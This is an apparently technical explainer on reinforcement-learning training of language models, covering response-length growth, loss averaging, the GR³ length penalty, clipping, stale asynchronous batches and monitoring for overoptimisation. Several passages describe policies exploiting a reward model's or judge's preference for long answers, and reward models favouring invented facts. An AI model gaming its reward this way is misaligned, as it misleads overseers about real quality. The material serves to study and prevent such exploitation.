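The evidence that incorrect responses get longer comes from training with verifiable rewards, but the averaging works the same way with a reward model. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics. Length rose along with reward under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, it kept rising after reward growth slowed, and incorrect answers on the test problems were much longer than under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO changes two divisions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

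*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones from a small Qwen3 model trained with sequence-level averaging. *R²PO* (2026) reports that, on 100 school mathematics problems, GRPO left correct answers at about 212 tokens but lengthened incorrect ones from 281 to 295.

Failed responses may also get longer on average because, as the policy improves, the problems it still gets wrong are the harder ones, which usually take more tokens. This can happen even if the policy's responses to each problem stay the same length.

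*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with training only on correct responses, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Under GRPO, incorrect responses first got shorter and then much longer, while correct ones lengthened only slightly. When the model trained only on correct responses, both kinds stayed about the same length. This suggests that penalizing incorrect responses contributes to the growth. But the two trained models did not perform equally well, since the one trained only on correct responses solved 54% of the puzzles and the GRPO one solved 71%.

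#### The trade-off in token-level averaging

Token-level averaging penalises every token in the failed responses equally, but it gives long responses more total weight. If a group has two correct responses of 100 tokens each and two failures of 400 each, the failures supply 800 of the 1,000 tokens and so get four-fifths of the weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this sign-length coupling. *EviRover* (2026) raises the same objection for agents, whose failed searches and repeated checks make their rollouts longer. A single long response can also dominate an update. If seven responses have 100 tokens each and the eighth has 1,300, the eighth supplies 65% of the tokens.

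The policy gradient also sums over all the tokens in a response, so this extra weight isn't really a bias. The stronger objection is that it makes updates noisier, and it also makes the logged loss harder to interpret. In the group with 100-token successes and 400-token failures, the loss before any gradient step is 0 with sequence-level averaging and 0.6 with token-level averaging. Huang and colleagues found that the loss drifted well above zero in their token-level runs, but longer failures would produce this drift whether or not they did any harm.

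Their alternative averages over the tokens of positive and negative responses separately, then weights each average by the number of responses in its set. They compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model and training problems | Sequence-level | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
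| Qwen3 1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced rule finished first three times out of four, though often by only a few tenths of a point. Token-level averaging finished last three times, even though its best checkpoints were competitive. Huang and colleagues argue that token-level averaging suits runs in which lengths vary widely but correct and incorrect responses have similar average lengths, and that sequence-level averaging suits the opposite case. The spread of lengths and the gap between those averages both change as the policy changes, so the better rule may also change during a run.

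### When longer answers are better

Some growth in length is useful. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Dr. GRPO removed the division by length, and responses still got longer as the reward rose.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tested how much length was useful by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with length penalties of different strengths. With the strongest penalty, the model used 6,316 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and solved 34.9%. With a weaker one, it used 8,381 tokens and solved 45.2%. With the weakest, it used 10,759 tokens and solved slightly fewer problems, 43.2%. The first 2,000 extra tokens therefore seem to have raised accuracy by about ten points, and the next 2,400 don't seem to have raised it further. When trained using GRPO without any length penalty, the model used 13,054 tokens and solved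 39.6%.

### How longer rollouts change the next batch

A reward model's preference for length can keep making responses longer as the policy changes. Suppose every extra token adds 0.01 points to the score. When the policy averages 100 tokens, a 120-token response has an advantage of +0.2. When the average reaches 200 tokens, that response has an advantage of −0.8, and a 220-token response has +0.2. Exceeding the current average by 20 tokens always gives the same advantage, so length keeps growing until the KL penalty balances the reward, the preference for length weakens, or responses reach the maximum length.

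The batches move towards lengths that are rare in the reward model's training data. Responses in the RLCD comparisons averaged 45 tokens, but those from Singhal and colleagues' policy averaged 94 after PPO. The reward model therefore scored many responses longer than most of those it was trained on.

KL is summed over tokens, so the KL penalty discourages longer responses, but often only weakly. At 0.01 nats per token, going from 100 to 230 tokens raises the KL from 1.0 to 2.3 nats. With Singhal and colleagues' coefficient of 0.04, that adds 0.05 points to the penalty, whereas the mean reward on WebGPT rose by 0.82.

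The effect of truncation depends on the reward. With verifiable rewards, a response that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer and counts as wrong, which pushes the policy to write less. This may explain why responses to AIME 2024 became shorter in one of Li and colleagues' runs, which trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with ordinary GRPO and limited training rollouts to 16,384 tokens. Those responses went from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, while responses to the easier MATH500 problems grew from 3,994 to 5,006. Averaging length over all prompts could hide both changes.

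A reward model can give an unfinished response a high score, so truncation may not discourage length at all. Once many responses reach the limit, the mean length also levels off, which can look as if the policy has settled. Sequence-level averaging further weakens the pressure against length because it divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, each token in a failed response that reaches the limit gets about a fortieth of the penalty that each token gets in a 100-token failure.

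Longer responses also increase the compute and time each batch takes. Doubling the mean length doubles the number of tokens to generate, and in a synchronous setup the policy update can't start until the longest response is finished.

### Group Relative Reward Rescaling

Li and colleagues' length penalty, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), reduces each reward according to the response's length relative to its group:

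R̂ = R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

R is the original reward between 0 and 1, ℓ is the response's length, ℓ̄ is the mean length in its group, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The chat experiments used Qwen3 models trained for 400 steps with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives their scores on two chat benchmarks, with the mean number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
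|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3 4B | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3 4B | GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3 8B | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3 8B | GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

GRPO doubled the length of the 8B model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, while GR³ kept it almost constant and scored higher. Li and colleagues' GRPO objective does not divide by response length, so the doubling probably came from the reward model rather than sequence-level averaging.

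GRPO raised the 4B model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, which isn't corrected for length, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, which is. At least part of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect a judge's preference for long answers. That preference can't explain the 8B model's gain with GR³, since its answers were hardly any longer.

#### Why the scale follows the group

A fixed limit is the same for every prompt, but hard problems need more tokens than easy ones, and the useful length changes during training. In one comparison on mathematics, limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens gave scores of 32.5 and 34.8 on AIME 2024, while GRPO scored 41.0 and GR³ scored 44.0. GR³ measures length relative to the group average, so a 600-token response counts as long in a group that averages 300 tokens and as short in one that averages 1,200.

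Li and colleagues measure length relative to the group's mean length rather than its standard deviation. When responses to an easy prompt become similar in length, the standard deviation shrinks, and a few extra tokens count as an extreme length. A method that used the standard deviation scored between 60.5 and 76.0 on MATH500, compared with 87.2 for GRPO.

#### Why the penalty multiplies the reward

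An additive penalty, such as R − λℓ, lets the policy earn reward by writing less even when its answers don't improve. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, the shortest has the highest penalised reward. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which comes entirely from the penalty, so the advantages are the same however small λ is. GR³ avoids this by multiplying the reward by a length factor, so wrong answers get zero reward whatever their length. In Li and colleagues' experiments, additive penalties quickly shortened the responses and lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

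Some methods apply the length penalty only to correct answers, which solves this problem for right-or-wrong rewards. But reward-model scores have no natural cutoff between right and wrong. When Li and colleagues penalised only responses that scored above a chosen threshold, every threshold they tried did worse than GRPO, and the responses became shorter than the initial model's.

#### How such a small penalty works

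Li and colleagues choose α by testing several values at the start of a run and looking for the largest one at which a response with the group's best reward and average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage. This gave 0.33 for mathematics but only 0.00133 for chat, where a response of twice the average length loses 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length.

The penalty probably works because the chat rewards saturate. Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer from each response's score, then use a sigmoid to convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Early in training, two responses with differences of 0 and 1 get rewards of 0.50 and 0.73, so the penalty hardly matters. Later, responses with differences of 6 and 7 get 0.9975 and 0.9991. If the better response is twice the average length and the other is average, the penalty removes about 85%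 of the better one's lead. This would also fit their observation that length first rose, then fell as the reward levelled off.

#### What a relative scale can't prevent

If every response in a group doubles in length, the ratio of each response's length to the group average, ℓ/ℓ̄, stays the same, and so do the rescaled rewards. In the chat set-up, a response 10% longer than average loses about 0.013% more of its reward than an average one, whether the average is 500 tokens or 5,000. If the reward model overrates longer answers by more than that, the policy can move to the new length, which then becomes the average for the next batch. Ten such 10% increases would make responses 2.6 times as long without strengthening the relative penalty.

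The 8B model showed no such growth in 400 steps, but the 4B model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto became 21% longer. The scale has no lower limit either. When nearly all the responses in a group have the top reward, the longer ones get negative advantages however small α is, so average length can keep falling. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every response has the top reward, but reward models rarely produce exact ties. Controlling average length would require a fixed reference, such as the SFT model's mean length on the same prompts.

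## What happens when a batch is older than the policy it trains?

Waiting for the longest response in each batch leaves hardware idle. Many teams avoid the wait by training on a stale batch, one that an earlier version of the policy generated. The batch's lag is the number of policy updates since that version.

Even ordinary on-policy training uses somewhat stale data. By the last of InstructGPT's eight minibatches, the policy had already changed seven times, and several passes over a batch add to the lag. In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate new rollouts while others train on earlier ones. The software that generates rollouts may also give a token a different probability from the software that trains the policy, even with the same weights. Lambert notes that recent results with language models therefore tend to fall slightly outside what the theoretical proofs cover.

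### The probability ratio and clipping

PPO and GRPO compare a token's current probability with its probability when the old policy sampled it:

ratio = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

For a token with advantage A, PPO's clipped objective is

min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

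Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the old policy sampled it and now has a probability of 0.30, so the ratio is 1.5. If the advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2, and the objective is the smaller one, 1.2. The objective stays at 1.2 for any probability above 0.24, so the gradient for this token is zero.

If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The smaller is the unclipped term, −1.5, so the gradient still lowers the probability until it reaches 0.16, where the ratio is 0.8. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move the probability further in the intended direction, but it never blocks an update that would reverse a move in the wrong direction.

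### What clipping doesn't limit

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that clipping doesn't bound the KL divergence between the old and new policies. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and a single large step can move a token's ratio well past the clipping limit. The token's gradient is then zero, which does nothing to bring the ratio back. Updates on other tokens can push it further because all tokens share the same parameters.

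Tokens that the old policy didn't sample have no ratio, so their probabilities can change by any amount. The limits also apply to each token separately, so a 200-token response becomes about 7 quadrillion times more probable if every token reaches a ratio of 1.2. Each new batch starts again from a ratio of 1, so a token's probability could rise from 2% to 12% in ten batches without exceeding its limit. Only the KL penalty measures distance from a reference that stays fixed between resets.

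Çağatan and colleagues replace clipping with a quadratic penalty and call the method CFPO:

ratio · A − |A| / (2ε) · (ratio − 1)²

For a positive advantage, this objective peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε. In the example with a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1, the objective's slope is 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5, so the gradient pulls the token's probability back toward 0.24. The clipped objective would leave it at 0.30.

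### Splitting a batch or reusing it

A trainer can get eight updates from one batch of rollouts by splitting it into eight minibatches and using each once, or by making eight passes over the whole batch. To compare these methods, Çağatan and colleagues trained 32 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics with verifiable rewards. They varied the number of minibatches and passes, up to eight of each, and used either GRPO or the quadratic penalty.

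Under GRPO, splitting fresh batches into as many as eight minibatches didn't cause a collapse, but training became unstable at around eight passes. Training with four passes was stable on its own, but could collapse when combined with more minibatches.

Lag alone can't explain the difference, since the eighth update comes seven updates after the rollouts in both cases. The reason may be that optimisers such as Adam rescale updates to a similar size. Eight updates from the same rollouts mostly point in the same direction, so they move the policy further than eight updates from different rollouts, whose random errors partly cancel.

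In separate runs without minibatches, the researchers raised the number of passes to 16. The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark for models already trained to follow instructions.

| Model and objective | Before RL | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 52.8% | 58.0% | 54.4% | 37.0% | 10.0% |
| 1.5B, CFPO | 52.8% | 54.4% | 53.4% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
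| 3B, GRPO | 64.5% | 65.6% | 61.2% | 45.0% | 8.0% |
| 3B, CFPO | 64.5% | 65.8% | 67.4% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| 7B, GRPO | 75.6% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 76.4% | 8.0% |
| 7B, CFPO | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 75.8% |

The quadratic penalty let the models tolerate more passes, but it hardly improved their best scores. Even with the penalty, a 7-billion-parameter base model, which hadn't learned to follow instructions before RL, fell to 20.6% after training with 16 passes. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model did worse on school mathematics with CFPO than with GRPO (57.0% against 72.9% at four passes), apparently because it more often left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language.

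In the 3-billion-parameter runs, the KL divergence between successive policies was similar under both objectives, which is evidence against the penalty working simply by making each update smaller.

Çağatan and colleagues also tested the penalty with a learned reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, making at least eight updates per batch. Clipping and CFPO had similar raw win rates on AlpacaEval, 18.2% and 17.1%, but correcting for response length lowered them to 7.3% for clipping and 11.3% for CFPO. Responses grew longer with clipping but not with CFPO, even though both used the same reward model, so the training objective can affect how far a policy exploits a reward model's preference for length. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, the score fell from 59.6 to 47.0 with clipping and to 55.6 with CFPO.

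### Importance weights

Importance weighting, which the reward-model correction applied to preference data, can also correct the policy gradient. The trainer weights each old response by how much more probable it has become:

E[ w(y) · A(y) · ∇ log π_new(y) ], with y drawn from π_old and w(y) = π_new(y) / π_old(y)

In the three-response example, suppose the policy has been updated twice but trains on a batch from the start of the run. As with the outdated critic, B gets an advantage of +0.50 instead of −0.29. Without weights, the expected gradient on B's logit is +0.15, so training reinforces a response it should discourage. With the weights from the reward-model bound (0.29 for A, 1.18 for B and 4.71 for C), the gradient is −0.10, the same as with fresh data.

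The correction makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted responses count for much of the batch. Researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size, which for N responses is

(Σ w)² / (N · Σ w²)

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, equals 1 for fresh data. In the example it is about 0.37, so 1,000 stale rollouts give roughly as precise an estimate as 370 fresh ones.

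The loss of effective sample size can be far greater for real responses, because a response's weight is the product of all its token ratios. Suppose the log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical token's probability has changed by about 5%. The effective sample size is then 61% of the batch size for 200-token responses and 0.7% for 2,000-token responses.

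In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and adds a baseline designed for off-policy data. They report stable training at a lag of up to 128 updates.

PPO and GRPO reduce noise by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This ignores any change in the probability of the prefix, so the gradient has some bias. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios as a single weight for the whole response. *Apriel-Reasoner* uses this method because it keeps the weights of short and long responses in the same range.

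Another option is to cap the weights (truncated importance sampling) or discard data with extreme weights (masked importance sampling). *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains that full weights are too noisy for the long responses in language-model training, so teams accept some bias in return for less variance. In the three-response example, a cap of 2 lowers C's weight from 4.71 to 2 and changes the gradient on B's logit to +0.04. This is closer to the correct −0.10 than the uncorrected value, but the remaining bias still gives it the wrong sign.

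### Generating and training at the same time

The most direct evidence on lag with learned reward models comes from summarisation. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on about 130,000 rollouts and judged the results with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They generated between 1 and 64 minibatches at a time, then made one update on each minibatch before generating more.

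PPO's win rate fell as the number of minibatches rose, though one and two minibatches gave similar results. But all the runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL, so stale data slowed PPO's progress without lowering its win rate at a given KL.

Online DPO, with pairs ranked by the reward model, tolerated stale data best. It was the only method tested that still learned reasonably well with 64 minibatches. Larger policies also tolerated more lag, but using a larger reward model did not increase tolerance.

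Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried up to three updates on the same minibatch. For the two smaller of three models, this raised the win rate for a given number of rollouts, but the policy had a higher KL from the reference model at the same win rate. A little reuse can therefore help when rollouts take a lot of compute, if the team can accept the higher KL.

Researchers have run generation and training in parallel, with the data one step behind the policy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model beat human-written answers in 57.2% of comparisons whether it was trained synchronously or asynchronously, but asynchronous training took 38% less time. On school mathematics with a verifiable reward, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of problems after 129 minutes of asynchronous training and 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training. These comparisons used online DPO, so they don't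 show that PPO would do equally well.

#### Updating the weights in the middle of a response

A fully asynchronous system can also replace the generating model's weights while responses are in progress. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) does this after every update. Generation pauses briefly, then each unfinished response continues under the new weights. Early tokens in a long response may therefore come from a much older policy than late ones.

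The generating software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. After a weight change, those results are out of date. Piché and colleagues keep the old results because recomputing them brought the rollouts only slightly closer to the current policy.

The PipelineRL paper compares its method with conventional training, which generates enough data for G updates and then stops generating while it makes them. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model on 17,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, with importance weights capped at 5. For a given number of rollouts, PipelineRL and conventional training with G = 8 or 16 reached the same reward. At G = 32, conventional training learned more slowly and became less stable, and at G = 64 it diverged.

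PipelineRL had a higher maximum lag than any of the stable conventional runs, yet its effective sample size was close to that of the G = 8 run. Maximum lag can be misleading because it may apply only to the first tokens of the longest responses.

Piché and colleagues express learning speed as the gain in reward per rollout multiplied by the number of rollouts per hour. If using stale data cut the gain per rollout by 20% but doubled the number of rollouts per hour, training would still be 1.6 times as fast. In their experiment, PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional training with G = 32. That figure is partly an estimate, because they simulated the conventional runs within PipelineRL and calculated how quickly an efficient implementation would have generated the rollouts.

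The choice of system may also affect the final result. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that PipelineRL consistently outperformed alternating phases of generation and training and had a higher estimated performance ceiling. PipelineRL worked equally well with a lag of 4 or 8 updates.

### How much lag is too much?

A limit on lag restricts how many updates old a batch can be, but not how large those updates are. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both lag and update size in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on mathematics with verifiable rewards, using GRPO without added correction for stale data. The generating software received new weights once every S updates. The table shows how many updates each run made before its reward collapsed. These counts were the same for both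 model sizes.

| Updates between new weights (S) | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when S multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. A team that doubles the interval should therefore expect to halve the learning rate.

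The timing of the collapse depended only on the learning rate. With S = 32, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ postponed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, the run remained stable for about 1,400 updates. A lower learning rate can make a bad configuration look stable if the team stops training too early.

The collapse times are approximate because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to a point when the generating software received new weights. They also ran most configurations only once. The thresholds probably don't carry over to other models. A Qwen3 8B model, trained on different problems, took twice as many updates to collapse at the same learning rates.

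Plain GRPO also collapsed at a lag of 32 in *GAC* (2026), which proposes a method for controlling gradient alignment. At a lag of 16, the method averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Other methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower. Corrections can evidently recover most of the performance lost to stale data, but some work better than others.

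#### Stale responses are longer and harder

In asynchronous training, a longer response is more likely to finish after the policy has changed. *DORA* (2026) examined 365,120 responses from runs that limited the lag to 3 updates. Fresh responses passed 58.9% of the time, and responses one update old passed 55.6% of the time. The median stale response was 47% longer than the median fresh one. Stale and fresh responses to equally hard problems were equally likely to pass, so the lower pass rate seems to come from problem difficulty rather than lag.

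This shows that the stale responses were about as good as fresh ones, but not that they gave the right gradient. In the three-response example, B is equally good in the old batch and the new one, yet the old batch pushes B's probability in the wrong direction.

GRPO adds to the delay because it can't compute advantages until every response in the group is complete, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while a finished response waits for training. A strict limit on lag keeps both small, but it may force generation or training to wait.

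Asynchrony can also change the mix of prompts. In *Apriel-Reasoner*'s first recorded batch of 2,928 rollouts, function-calling tasks made up 20.5% of the completed responses, although the target was 10%. Logic puzzles made up 5.7% instead of 15%. The trainer corrected this by sampling more prompts from task types that had fallen behind their targets. By step 250, the average deviation was less than 0.03 percentage points.

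### Different probabilities from the same weights

Rollouts can be off-policy even when the lag is zero, because teams usually generate them with software built for fast inference and update the policy with separate training software. *Beyond Precision* traces the mismatch between the two to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 101.

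Suppose the inference software sampled a token with a probability of 0.20, and the training software gives it 0.25 with the same weights and 0.30 a few updates later. The full ratio is 1.5, the product of a mismatch of 1.25 and a policy change of 1.2. If the trainer recalculates the old probability itself, its ratio is 1.2 and leaves out the mismatch. If it uses the inference software's probability, the ratio is already 1.25 before the first update, so a rounding error causes clipping to stop a token with a positive advantage from contributing to the update.

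*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect by building a system where the two sets of probabilities agree. It found that mismatch alone can destabilise training in a wide range of set-ups, and that neither way of computing the old probability fully removes the problem. Carefully configured combinations of existing corrections performed nearly as well as the system without mismatch.

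The problem can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. If two subnetworks have nearly equal routing scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model uses, and this may change the output substantially. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that makes the training and inference software choose the same subnetworks.

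*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the mismatch in place but changes how the trainer caps it. The paper measures mismatch as a shift in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A shift of 1 multiplies a 10% probability by 2.3 but a 90% probability by only 1.07. An ordinary cap of 2 on the probability ratio would limit the first token but not the second, although both have the same underlying error. Capping the shift instead limits the ratio more strictly for high-probability tokens. With verifiable rewards, this method had the highest average score among those tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

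More precise arithmetic can reduce the mismatch at its source. *Apriel-Reasoner* uses 32-bit numbers for the final calculation of token probabilities in both generation and training, while the rest of the model uses 16-bit numbers.

In *Beyond Precision*'s experiments, capping or discarding extreme weights sometimes only delayed a training collapse. The paper recommends changing the learning rate on a schedule instead. Song and colleagues found that a lower learning rate can also merely delay a collapse, so a team that tries a schedule should continue the run well past the point where the earlier run failed.

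## What do training teams monitor, and when do they intervene?

A reward collapse is easy to see on a training curve. Overoptimisation is harder to notice because the reward keeps rising, and KL and response length can rise in good runs as well as bad ones.

In 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* compared the training curves of a 7-billion-parameter chat model with judgements from people and GPT-4. Under plain PPO, the reward rose and the losses converged smoothly, but the judges didn't find the responses correspondingly better. As the reward and the judgements diverged, the KL and response length rose and perplexity fell. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means the policy is very sure of what it writes.)

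The extra curves for length and perplexity are useful warnings of instability, but they can't confirm it. Early in training, both changed in much the same way under every method the researchers tried, including the stable ones.

Even the full objective, with the KL penalty included, can be misleading. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* trained summarisation models with four random seeds for each model size. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended with KLs of about 50 and 85 nats. With β at 0.05, the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards, yet their penalised reward was still higher. GPT preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Reading a few of the summaries showed that the policy had started running words together without spaces.

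### Measurements to read together

#### Proxy reward and an independent judge

The most direct test for overoptimisation is to have a second judge compare each checkpoint's responses on a fixed set of prompts. If the proxy reward rises while the policy's win rate under that judge falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.

This test misses any bias that the judge and the reward model share, such as a preference for long answers. It also misses small changes. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a two-point drop may be noise.

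Teams can also use the judge to test the reward model before RL begins. GPT-3.5 agreed with the summarisation project's 1-billion-parameter reward models on only about 40% of preference pairs, compared with 73% for the 2.8-billion-parameter models and 77% for the 6.9-billion-parameter ones. Both badly overoptimised runs were at the smallest size.

#### Reward within length bands

Comparing responses of similar length shows how much of an improvement comes from writing more. In the summarisation project, PPO beat SFT at every length, so length couldn't explain the whole gain. Reward whitening, which divides rewards by their standard deviation in each minibatch, seemed to make the summaries worse mainly because it made them shorter. At equal lengths, the models with and without it performed about the same.

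Comparing responses within length bands can't detect other superficial changes, such as a more confident tone, or show whether the extra length is useful. PPO's win rate rose with summary length, which could mean that GPT-3.5 is biased towards long summaries or that long summaries are better. The method also needs enough responses from both models in each band, as Singhal and colleagues' results showed.

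#### KL per token and KL per response

If the KL per response quadruples while the KL per token stays the same, the responses have become about four times as long. If both quadruple, the policy has moved further at each token. In the two failed summarisation runs, no summary could exceed 53 tokens, so length can't explain the high KL. A KL of 85 nats means at least 1.6 nats per token.

Neither figure shows whether the movement was useful. In *Secrets of RLHF*, a run with a KL penalty improved the responses while its KL stayed close to zero. The per-token average can also hide a change concentrated in a few places. Five tokens with a KL of 1 nat each raise the average of a 200-token response by 0.025 nats per token. In the summarisation project, the trained models differed from the pretrained model mostly at the beginning and end of a summary.

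Confusing nats per token with nats per response can make a KL limit meaningless. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) gives the target of its adaptive KL controller as 6.0 nats per token, which would let a 50-token response drift 300 nats. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 6 nats for a whole 24-token continuation, so "per token" may be a mistake.

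#### The share of clipped tokens

When a trainer makes several updates per batch, the share of tokens whose probability ratios fall outside the clipping limits indicates how far those updates are moving the policy. A sudden rise suggests the learning rate is too high, the batch is too stale, or the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens. The share doesn't measure whether the policy is moving in a good direction, and it covers only tokens the old policy sampled.

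A value of zero is ambiguous because every ratio is 1 both when each batch gets only one gradient step and when the policy isn't training at all. Haque and colleagues found the second case in some set-ups that train low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. The software had marked the adapters as non-trainable without warning, so the run still generated rollouts and computed a loss, but the policy never changed.

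Ratios that differ from 1 before the first gradient step are a sign of another kind of fault. The summarisation project turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because dropout gives the same token a different probability each time. Haque and colleagues saw ratios above a million in the first steps of training models with fewer than 200 million parameters. They attribute these to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic and switched the whole PPO loop to 32-bit numbers.

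#### Fresh labels on current rollouts

Teams can label pairs of the policy's latest responses to measure how accurate the reward model is on the kind of responses it now scores in training. This can show whether a problem comes from the reward model or from optimisation, which the other measurements can't do reliably.

Low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that training has become harmful. In the three-response example with one wrong score, the gold reward was still rising after accuracy fell below 50%, so a team should also check whether higher-scoring responses tend to get better ratings.

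The labels don't cover responses that the policy no longer writes. A small sample can be misleading. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 2.3 points. Accuracy also varies with the source of the comparisons. The summarisation project's 1-billion-parameter reward models got 51% of pairs right in one batch of human comparisons and 77% in another.

It may help to label some pairs whose scores differ by an unusually large amount. *Secrets of RLHF* examined the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most with human judgements. The Chinese model had given higher scores to longer answers with invented facts, and the English model had given low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information.

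### Complete recipes

The table compares three published combinations of settings. PPO-max is the recipe from *Secrets of RLHF*, and its batch size, learning rate and KL coefficient come from the tests used to develop it.

| | PPO-max (2023) | Summarisation reproduction (2024) | Nemotron-Cascade (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | GRPO |
| Policy size | 7B | 1B to 6.9B | 8B and 14B |
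| Reward model size | 7B | Same as policy | 72B |
| KL coefficient | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Policy learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Use of each batch | Four minibatches of 32 | Four passes over 512 rollouts | One update |

PPO-max normalises and clips rewards using their running mean and variance, and trains the critic before the policy. It also clips gradients and the critic's loss, keeps few old rollouts, and mixes in pretraining text. The researchers chose these components after testing alternatives. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. Tight clipping kept training stable for a while, but the KL and other measurements kept drifting. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability, and the researchers preferred the KL penalty because the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings.

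PPO-max training remained stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, annotators preferred the trained model in 62% of comparisons and the SFT model in 5%. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. However, plain PPO-max lowered the Chinese model's scores on a knowledge exam, and adding pretraining text reduced this drop.

*OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a training library, lists many of the same measures. It also gives the critic a higher learning rate than the policy and normalises advantages across all GPUs.

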